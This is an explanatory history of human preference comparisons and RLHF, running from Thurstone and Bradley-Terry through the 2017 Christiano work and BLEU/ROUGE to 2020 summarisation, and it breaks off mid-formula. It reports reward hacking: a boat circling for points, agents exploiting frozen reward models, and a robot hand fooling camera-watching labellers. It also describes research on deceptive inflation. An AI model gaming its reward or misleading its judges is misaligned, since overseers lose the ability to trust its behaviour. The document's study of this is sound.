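# Why AI developers turned from fixed benchmarks to human preference comparisons

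## What benchmarks, preference comparisons and reward models are

AI developers need to know whether a system is good and whether a new version improves on the old one. For decades they usually used a fixed test with an answer key. Since 2017 they have increasingly relied on people to compare two outputs for the same input and say which is better. Developers use these choices both to rank finished systems and to train new ones.

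Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has just died. There is no single correct letter for a program to check the reply against. A tester could store one good letter and count how many of its words appear in the reply, but a clumsy letter full of stock phrases might score higher than an excellent one that uses different words. A reader comparing two drafts may know immediately which she would send, even if she can't say what makes a good letter of condolence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most in cases like this, where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The founders of Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous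 models, gave much the same reason for using votes when they opened it in 2023.

### Tests with an answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a predetermined way of scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval contains programming problems, each with tests that the code must pass. An automatic metric is a formula that scores a text without a human reader. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with one a person wrote. BLEU scores translations in a similar way.

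Fixed tests with known answers are popular partly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes several limits. Questions with set answers leave out the open-ended back-and-forth of ordinary use. A test that never changes can leak into the training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. For many complex tasks, nobody can establish a correct answer.

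Only the last of these difficulties requires human judgement. New questions address leakage and can still have an answer key, as those in a weekly programming contest do. Chiang and colleagues therefore treat the source of the questions and the method of scoring as separate choices. The turn to preference comparisons changed how models were scored, though Arena also used new questions.

### Ranking systems and training them

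A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs for the same input is better. The judge may be a labeller (a person paid to make such choices or to write example answers) or a member of the public. The simpler use of these judgements is to measure how systems compare. If readers choose system A's letters over system B's 70 times out of 100, A ranks above B, and with enough readers many systems can be ranked this way.

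Researchers call the model in training a policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. For any request, it gives each possible reply some probability. A reward is a number that grades an output. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. A chess program's reward can come from the rules of the game, which determine whether it won, lost or drew. There are no such rules for grading a letter of condolence, and labellers could hardly read every draft that a training run produces.

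Developers get around this with a second model, called a reward model. It learns from human comparisons to give any output a score that predicts what people would prefer, and developers use these scores in place of the labellers' judgement. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that developers learn the reward in RLHF from preferences and can control it, whereas in a game the environment fixes the reward.

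*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps for training a policy to summarize Reddit posts. Labellers choose between pairs of summaries. The researchers fit a reward model to those choices and train the policy to score highly on it. They can then collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and repeat the process. They also used comparisons to evaluate each finished model, measuring how often people preferred its summary to a human-written one. Bai and colleagues likewise used crowdworkers' choices for both training and evaluation.

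Ranking and training use the same arithmetic but score different things. A ranking gives each system one score, and people have voted on every system in the list. In training, the reward model scores each output separately, and it has to extrapolate because people have read almost none of the outputs the policy will produce.

### Where paired comparison comes from

The method is much older than AI. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of a child's drawing. He started from the fact that a judge who compares the same two specimens on different days does not always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. The worse specimen sometimes wins if the two are close in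 quality, but almost never if they are far apart, so the share of wins shows how far apart their typical values are. In the simplest version of his law, where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, a specimen that wins 76% of the time has a typical value one standard deviation above the other's. Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, and he considered its independence from physical measurement the law's chief characteristic.

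Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that AI developers use in 1952, after Bradley became interested in the problem through taste tests. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that paired comparison suits experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available", and tasting only a few samples at a time also limits fatigue. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. The model differs from Thurstone's in the shape of the curve that turns a gap in quality into a chance of winning, but in practice the two usually give very similar results.

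### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a single score, s, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

With equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half. If A is ahead by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1 divided by 1.37, or about 0.73. A lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary and only the differences between scores matter. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

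Leaderboards often convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion multiplies scores from the formula above by 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174.

| Lead in score | Lead in chess points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% |

Bai and colleagues multiply by 174. Arena says it multiplies by 400, the right factor for scores expressed in powers of ten, and then adds 1,000 to bring the scores into the range of chess ratings. Its staff call the step "purely cosmetic".

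Nobody knows the scores beforehand, so statisticians look for the ones that make the observed choices most probable. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters picked version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 trials (80%), and the fitted scores imply 83%. No taster compared version 3 with version 4, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2, so the scores still provide an estimate: version 3 has a 62% chance of beating version 4. Leaderboards rely on the same property to rank two models that have seldom been compared directly. Training a reward model involves the same kind of fitting, except that a neural network computes the score from the text. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will behave, still uses the formula to fit human choices and counts a tie as half a preference for each side.

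A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, and the model makes a strong assumption to describe them all with 99 free numbers. It cannot represent a pattern like rock, paper, scissors. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time, even if people would choose differently. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data on food and consumer products well. Where it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have been responding to that.

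### Why not marks out of ten?

Labellers could simply grade each letter from one to ten. The trouble is that people use such scales differently, and one person's seven is another's five. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Arena because they saw little prospect of holding so many users to one grading standard. A comparison needs no shared scale, only a preference between two things on view. It also cancels some of the variation within one person. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood will see more merit in both specimens at once, which raises two separate marks but need not change the choice between them. (He noted an opposite effect as well, in which one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, but he thought it slight for things as complex as handwriting.)

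Votes on Arena now offer a large test of this old argument, because voters can make an absolute judgment by choosing "both are bad" instead of picking a winner or declaring a tie. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, the year with most of the data. The rise also appeared within the votes of the same individuals, as far as network addresses can identify them, so a change in who was voting does not explain it. Better models had most likely raised people's standards.

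This kind of drift can completely hide progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Anyone looking only at these absolute verdicts would have concluded that nothing had improved. The verdicts can still be useful with some correction. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers used other unchanged models, judged in the same month, as a reference.

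Comparisons also lose information. A choice between two letters shows which one the rater preferred, but not whether the letters were good or bad. This is one reason to include a button like Arena's "both are bad", or to ask for ratings as well, as Stiennon and colleagues did with a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and coverage.

A choice also does not record how strongly the judge felt. The gap between two fitted scores measures how consistently people choose one item over the other, not how much better they think it is. Suppose two condolence letters are identical except that one misspells the dead man's name once. Nearly every reader will pick the correct one, so the model will score the two far apart, although fixing the spelling would make them identical. If one letter wins every comparison, no finite score fits.

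Judges can also disagree with each other. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper gives a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge ranked diet 1 far below the other two, while the second ranked it top. Their pooled choices gave the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which made the diets look roughly alike and described neither judge's preferences. Thurstone had warned that extending his law from one observer to a group was safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way". A reward model that gives each reply one score, whoever is reading, depends on the same condition holding for its labellers.

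### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a concern for both benchmarks and reward models. A benchmark score can rise because developers have prepared for the benchmark, with little gain elsewhere. A reward model can fail in the same way because its score is only a proxy for what people would say if they checked each output carefully. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes reward models in these terms and adds that people's preferences can also miss what matters. Training on comparisons therefore uses people's choices as a proxy for quality and the reward model's predictions as a proxy for those choices, and either proxy can be wrong.

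In 2017 researchers used comparisons to teach behaviour to simulated robots and game-playing programs. They applied the method to summaries in 2019 and 2020, and to general-purpose assistants by 2022. Around then others began to measure what happens when training optimises a reward model's score too far. Public voting on chatbots started in 2023. Soon afterwards, researchers began using language models as judges in place of people and studying what voters reward besides quality. In 2025 a dispute arose over whether the leading vote-based ranking was fair. Developers never relied on human preference alone, however. From 2024 they made tasks with checkable answers central to training again, and in 2025 and 2026 evaluators increasingly tested models on real work, either by having experts compare the results or by measuring an outcome.

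## 2017: learning a goal from comparisons of behaviour

By 2017 reinforcement learning had done best in games and other settings where a program could compute the reward. Most tasks have no built-in score. To train a robot to scramble an egg, an engineer would have to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a number that is high only when the egg is properly scrambled. If the formula is slightly off, training can produce a robot that earns a high reward and ruins the egg.

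### A boat race without a finish

Even a game's own score can be the wrong reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, reaching each one just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

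OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The score therefore served as both the training reward and the test result, and the circling boat scored higher than people who completed the course.

DeepMind (2020) later used the boat as an example of reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping rewards steps towards a goal, which makes the goal easier to learn but can change which behaviour earns the most reward. OpenAI proposed human feedback as one remedy. Anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop it circling.

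### Earlier attempts to learn from human judgement

Researchers had already trained simpler agents this way. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. A model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents averaged about 66 lines per game. Some other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers would expect more as an agent improved. Chen and colleagues later found the same kind of drift in standards in Arena's "both are bad" votes.

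Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons instead in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their system showed an expert two short runs from the same starting point and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. It then looked for policies that would explain the answers, and chose new questions on which two plausible policies would behave differently. This worked on four standard control problems, including riding a simulated bicycle. But the expert was a program that already knew the target behaviour, so the tests could not show how well the method would work with people.

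Harder tasks also seemed to need too much human time. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, and nobody can watch all of it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work at OpenAI, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He considered using simulated feedback in the first version, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

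### How the 2017 method works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge a small sample of an agent's behaviour, then used those judgements to train a reward model to score the rest.

The agent begins by acting at random. From time to time the system shows a labeller two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. The labeller picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* includes the instructions, which tell labellers to "select the one in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Labellers for the Atari tasks first played each game for five minutes.

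The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. Adding these up gives the clip a total, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two totals into P(1 beats 2), the chance that the labeller will choose the first clip. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss, summed over all the comparisons so far, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1)]

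Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the labeller chose the first clip, and the reverse if she chose the second. A tie makes both one half, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Suppose the first clip's total is ahead by 2, so the formula gives it an 88% chance of being chosen. If the labeller chooses it, the comparison adds only 0.13 to the loss. If she chooses the other clip, it adds 2.13, and training pushes the two totals towards each other or reverses their order. The labeller never says which moment of a clip decided her choice. The network has to infer this from many comparisons, for instance from repeated choices of clips in which an enemy ship explodes.

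People also occasionally press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The plain formula allows for mistakes on close pairs but gives them almost no chance when one clip is far ahead. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which changes the predicted chance from P to 0.05 + 0.9P. This keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. When one clip leads by 10, a mistake adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula but only about 3 with the allowance, so a single mistake distorts the model much less.

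A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the predicted rewards. The agent keeps acting while people label clips and the reward model is fitted to their choices. The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and used the average of their predictions to train the agent. To decide which clips to show next, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent labellers the ones on which the three models disagreed most. Selecting pairs this way made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found it no better than choosing clips at random in a follow-up on Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

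### Results on tasks with a known score

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the result. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the score on the screen. They compared agents trained on human choices with agents trained on the true reward. They also trained agents on choices from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, which showed how well the method works when the judge makes no mistakes.

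On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged walker move forward, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 computed comparisons, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may give more guidance along the way, since it credits any behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as computed ones to equally useful, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked significantly better. The researchers had asked labellers to prioritise standing upright, and this helped the robot more than the simple bonus for staying upright in the original reward.

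The seven Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 computed comparisons were enough for agents to match or come close to the results of training on the true reward. Agents approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never got near it on Space Invaders and Breakout, although they improved a great deal. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game usually gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of computed comparisons, and often about as good as those from 3,300. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about Qbert and Breakout, writing in *Learning through human feedback* that the method "failed to work at all" there.

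In Enduro, a driving game that awards points for passing other cars, an agent trained on human judgement did better than one trained on the true reward. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent learned from that. This is reward shaping, as in the boat race, but here it led the agent to the real goal.

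These results from human comparisons come from one training run per task, while the curves for computed choices average three or five runs, so differences between individual games may be partly luck. One of the researchers also supplied the comparisons for two of the eight robot tasks, which makes those two tasks a weaker test of what outsiders can teach.

The saving in human time is much less doubtful. In an Atari run, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. That is consistent with the paper's figure of less than 1%, though its published abstract gives about 0.1%. Each comparison took a labeller three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of labelling. In its preprint, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage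 would cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Labelling was no longer the overwhelming cost, so there was little to gain from reducing it much further.

### Teaching a backflip

The method is most useful when there is no score at all. In the best-known example, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

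For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that combined its height, the movement of its joints and its backward slide, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Someone who can recognise a good backflip wouldn't necessarily know to choose those weights. The handwritten reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

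Christiano and colleagues taught two other behaviours in the same way. A simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars, although the game's score rewards passing them. Changes in the background disrupted its driving. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves, so the people judging knew exactly what behaviour was wanted. There was no true reward to measure the results against, so the evidence of success is the videos.

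### Comparisons or numerical scores

The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores, especially for robot movements. They then used computed feedback to test what other effects this choice had. One version of the reward model learned which of two clips had the higher true reward, and the other learned how much reward each clip had.

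Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where rewards vary so widely in size that exact amounts are hard to predict. A comparison only requires predicting their order. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The researchers had already reduced each Atari reward to little more than its sign, so the problem of scale hardly arose. The numerical scores were perfectly accurate, so the test didn't measure how inconsistent people are. Comparisons would therefore keep this advantage even if every labeller could give exact marks.

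The reward model also learned much more from a clip of one or two seconds than from a single frame. Labellers took only slightly longer to judge the clip, because they spent most of their time understanding the situation.

### Why the comparisons have to continue

In another test the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then left the reward model unchanged. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

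A beginner at Pong misses the ball often and rarely scores, so early clips probably contain much more information about losing points than about winning them. A reward model trained on those clips can predict the labellers' choices quite well and still have learned only part of the goal. As training continues, the agent reaches situations that no labeller has judged, and the model has to extrapolate to score them. Good accuracy on earlier clips offers little protection against errors in these new situations. The errors do not cancel out, because the agent is trained to maximise predicted reward and so favours behaviour that the model overrates over behaviour that it underrates.

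A larger set of comparisons doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs on nine Atari games, each trained on up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout the run, and used them unchanged to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. Careless labelling can't explain this, because the choices used to train the reward models were computed from the true score. The new agents had found behaviour that did not appear in the comparisons.

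When labelling continues during training, behaviour that exploits the reward model soon appears in the clips, the judge rejects it, and the reward model then scores it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the comparisons had stopped. Even with continued labelling, the real score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

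Christiano and colleagues scheduled their comparisons with this in mind. In the Atari games, they collected 500 before training began and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000, so that comparisons of old behaviour would not outweigh those of the agent's current behaviour.

### What the judge cannot see

Continued labelling works only if labellers recognize bad behaviour. In one example from OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to labellers to be holding the object. The reward model correctly predicted that people would approve, so the agent was not exploiting a gap in the model, as the Pong agent had. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the prediction. The researchers fixed the problem by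 adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labellers judge depth.

Lang, Foote and colleagues later analysed this kind of failure mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume a judge who sees only part of what happens and makes a best guess about the rest. If the behaviour that looks best to this judge is not the best, training for approval leads to at least one of two problems. With "deceptive inflation", the judge overrates the agent's behaviour more than before, as happened with the hand. With "overjustification", the agent gives up some real performance to make its good behaviour easier to see. A robot hand might, for example, keep stopping work to hold the object up to the camera. Neither problem requires an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves of.

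Labellers can mislead an agent even when they see everything. The paid labellers hired by Ibarz and colleagues often preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This kind of encouragement had helped in Enduro, but here it often left agents stuck in repetitive and useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge the labellers also penalized the character's death, which does not lower the score. Agents trained on human choices scored clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong than agents trained on computed choices.

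Comparisons are also limited because even a careful judge can only favour something the agent has already done. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that started from random behaviour made no progress from comparisons alone, because they almost never did anything worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues overcame this in Montezuma's Revenge by first training the agent to imitate recordings of a human player. In Private Eye, they also had to train the reward model on the recordings, automatically marking the human's clips as better than the agent's.

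Amodei said in June 2017 that the results were so far limited to very simple environments, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). Christiano already considered language the most important place to try the method next. That summer, he and a colleague built a prototype using an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving took up the idea in 2018 and finished its first project on language models in 2019.

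## 2019 to 2020: human comparisons against word-overlap scores in summarisation

The language project that OpenAI finished in 2019 included summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, so OpenAI could test whether people's choices between summaries were a better guide to quality.

### How BLEU and ROUGE score a text

Automatic metrics became popular because human evaluation was slow. Developers of translation systems changed their programs daily, while a human evaluation could take weeks or months. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a score that a computer could calculate at almost no cost. They assumed a machine's translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. BLEU therefore compares it with one or more translations written in advance by people, called references.

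The program takes every run of one, two, three or four words in the machine's translation and works out what share of the runs of each length also occur in a reference. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference. Without this rule, the word "the" written seven times would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the score is 2 out of 7. BLEU then combines the four shares:

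BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation. Without this penalty, the output "of the" would get full marks for its single words and its one two-word run whenever a reference contained that phrase. Against a 16-word reference, the penalty multiplies its score by less than a thousandth.

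Lin adapted the idea to summaries in *ROUGE* (2004), noting that even a simple human evaluation on the scale of one annual conference would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the machine's text, the reverse of what BLEU measures. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

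None of these counts depends on meaning. Lin gives the example of the reference "police killed the gunman", for which ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L does put the first of these ahead. But if the true summary uses different words from the reference, a false one can win on all three measures:

| Summary | Words matched (ROUGE-1) | Pairs matched (ROUGE-2) | Longest shared sequence (ROUGE-L) |
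|---|---|---|---|
| "The gunman killed police" (false) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| "Officers shot the attacker dead" (true) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

A version of BLEU that uses only single words and word pairs gives the false summary 0.58 and the true one 0. The full formula gives both 0, because neither shares a run of three words with the reference. Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could score individual sentences wrongly, but they expected the errors to average out over a whole test set, especially with references by several translators.

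### How closely the scores followed human judgement

Early evidence for BLEU showed close agreement with human ratings, but it came from only five sets of translations. Papineni and colleagues scored translations from Chinese, three sets by commercial programs and two by people. Average BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who read only the English and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. But the large gap between the human and machine translations made a high correlation easier to get.

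By 2006 researchers routinely reported a higher BLEU score as proof of better translation, often without showing any translated sentences. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn objected to this in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). They calculated that the pieces of one machine-translated sentence could go in at least 40,320 orders, nearly all of them gibberish, without lowering its score.

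In a 2005 competition in translation from Arabic, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped to produce it by choosing among automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result. Among the other six entries, all statistical systems of similar design, BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much of the original meaning the translations conveyed. With the edited entry included, they accounted for only 14%. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking small changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

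Conversation is harder to score by overlap than translation because sensible replies to the same message can share no words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something more active. A model that instead agrees and mentions a new film about Turing gets a BLEU score of 0. On conversations from Twitter, the usual four-word version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, and ROUGE 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the researchers could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. When they split the human raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, so inconsistent rating does not explain the metrics' weak results.

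*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 metrics on computer-written sentences about hotels and restaurants. None correlated even moderately with people's ratings of individual sentences. The highest positive correlation, 0.33, came from counting words. The metrics were more dependable when averaged over a whole system's output. They were also better at detecting sentences that people rated as bad than at separating average sentences from good ones, so they would become less useful as systems improved.

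### 2019: labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced word-overlap scores with a reward model trained on people's choices. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Freelancers working through the company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four outputs, so they could compare several outputs after reading the text once. A four-item version of the Bradley-Terry formula turned the choices into scores.

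The method worked well for simple matters of style. GPT-2 learned from about 5,000 human choices to continue passages from books in a happier tone. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and to those of a model trained on an automatic sentiment classifier's scores 77% of the time.

For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 choices on each of two datasets. One contained Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters themselves, usually headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The other, CNN/Daily Mail, contained news articles with highlights that served as reference summaries. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news.

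The model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences word for word from the post on Reddit, and 98% from the article on news. It showed some skill in choosing what to copy, usually skipping greetings and other preambles. But labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate the references. On news, the figures were 29 and 19. The researchers told labellers to penalise false information but did not mention copying, so the training reinforced copying as the safest way to avoid mistakes.

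This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is right. Agreement rates supported them. When two of the researchers independently picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from random choices. (The paper's main text gives 46% for this, which its appendix lists as the rate between two labellers.)

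ROUGE ranked the copying model below the model that imitated references on both datasets, while labellers preferred the copying model 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. The researchers could not simply accept the labellers' preferences, because the labellers were not judging what the researchers meant by quality. Asking the same labellers again would not have revealed the problem, since a model trained on their preferences will do well when they judge it.

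Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the model trained, as in the 2017 work on robots and games, which made their quality harder to control. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that person's choices had often already been used to train the reward model. The team planned to switch to collecting labels in large batches, so that there would be time to check them.

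### 2020: teaching the labellers the task

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, made this change and put far more effort into training and managing the labellers. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote detailed instructions. New labellers went through paid training that explained which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who passed could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers by video. The team paid by the hour, so labellers earned nothing extra by rushing, and dismissed those who performed worst.

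Before reading a Reddit post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by its clarity and accuracy.

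The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. On a subset containing only summaries from one model trained by imitation, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Across all the comparisons used for training, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 38% from 2019, because guessing between two summaries is right half the time. Still, labellers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which had been far from true before.

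Much of the remaining disagreement came from pairs with no clear winner. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they could discuss a pair first. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found that labellers split 11 to 11 between two of the dataset's summaries of a post about a road trip, both of which asked whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. For another post, all 22 chose the same summary. To see how the level of agreement affects training, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement predicted people's choices much less accurately than the others. The best model was trained on a mixture of easy and difficult pairs.

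### The reward model and the penalty for drifting

Stiennon and colleagues used models of the same type as GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. They first trained a model on Reddit posts to imitate the reference summaries. Copies of this supervised model became the starting points for both the policy and the reward model. For a post x and a summary y, the reward model produces one score, r(x, y). Each comparison contributes this loss:

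loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the 2017 method also used. But this reward model scores only complete summaries, not each step in writing them, so a well-written opening earns no separate reward if the rest is false.

The policy then writes summaries and learns from their scores through PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers did not train it on the reward model's score alone. The full reward was:

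R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]
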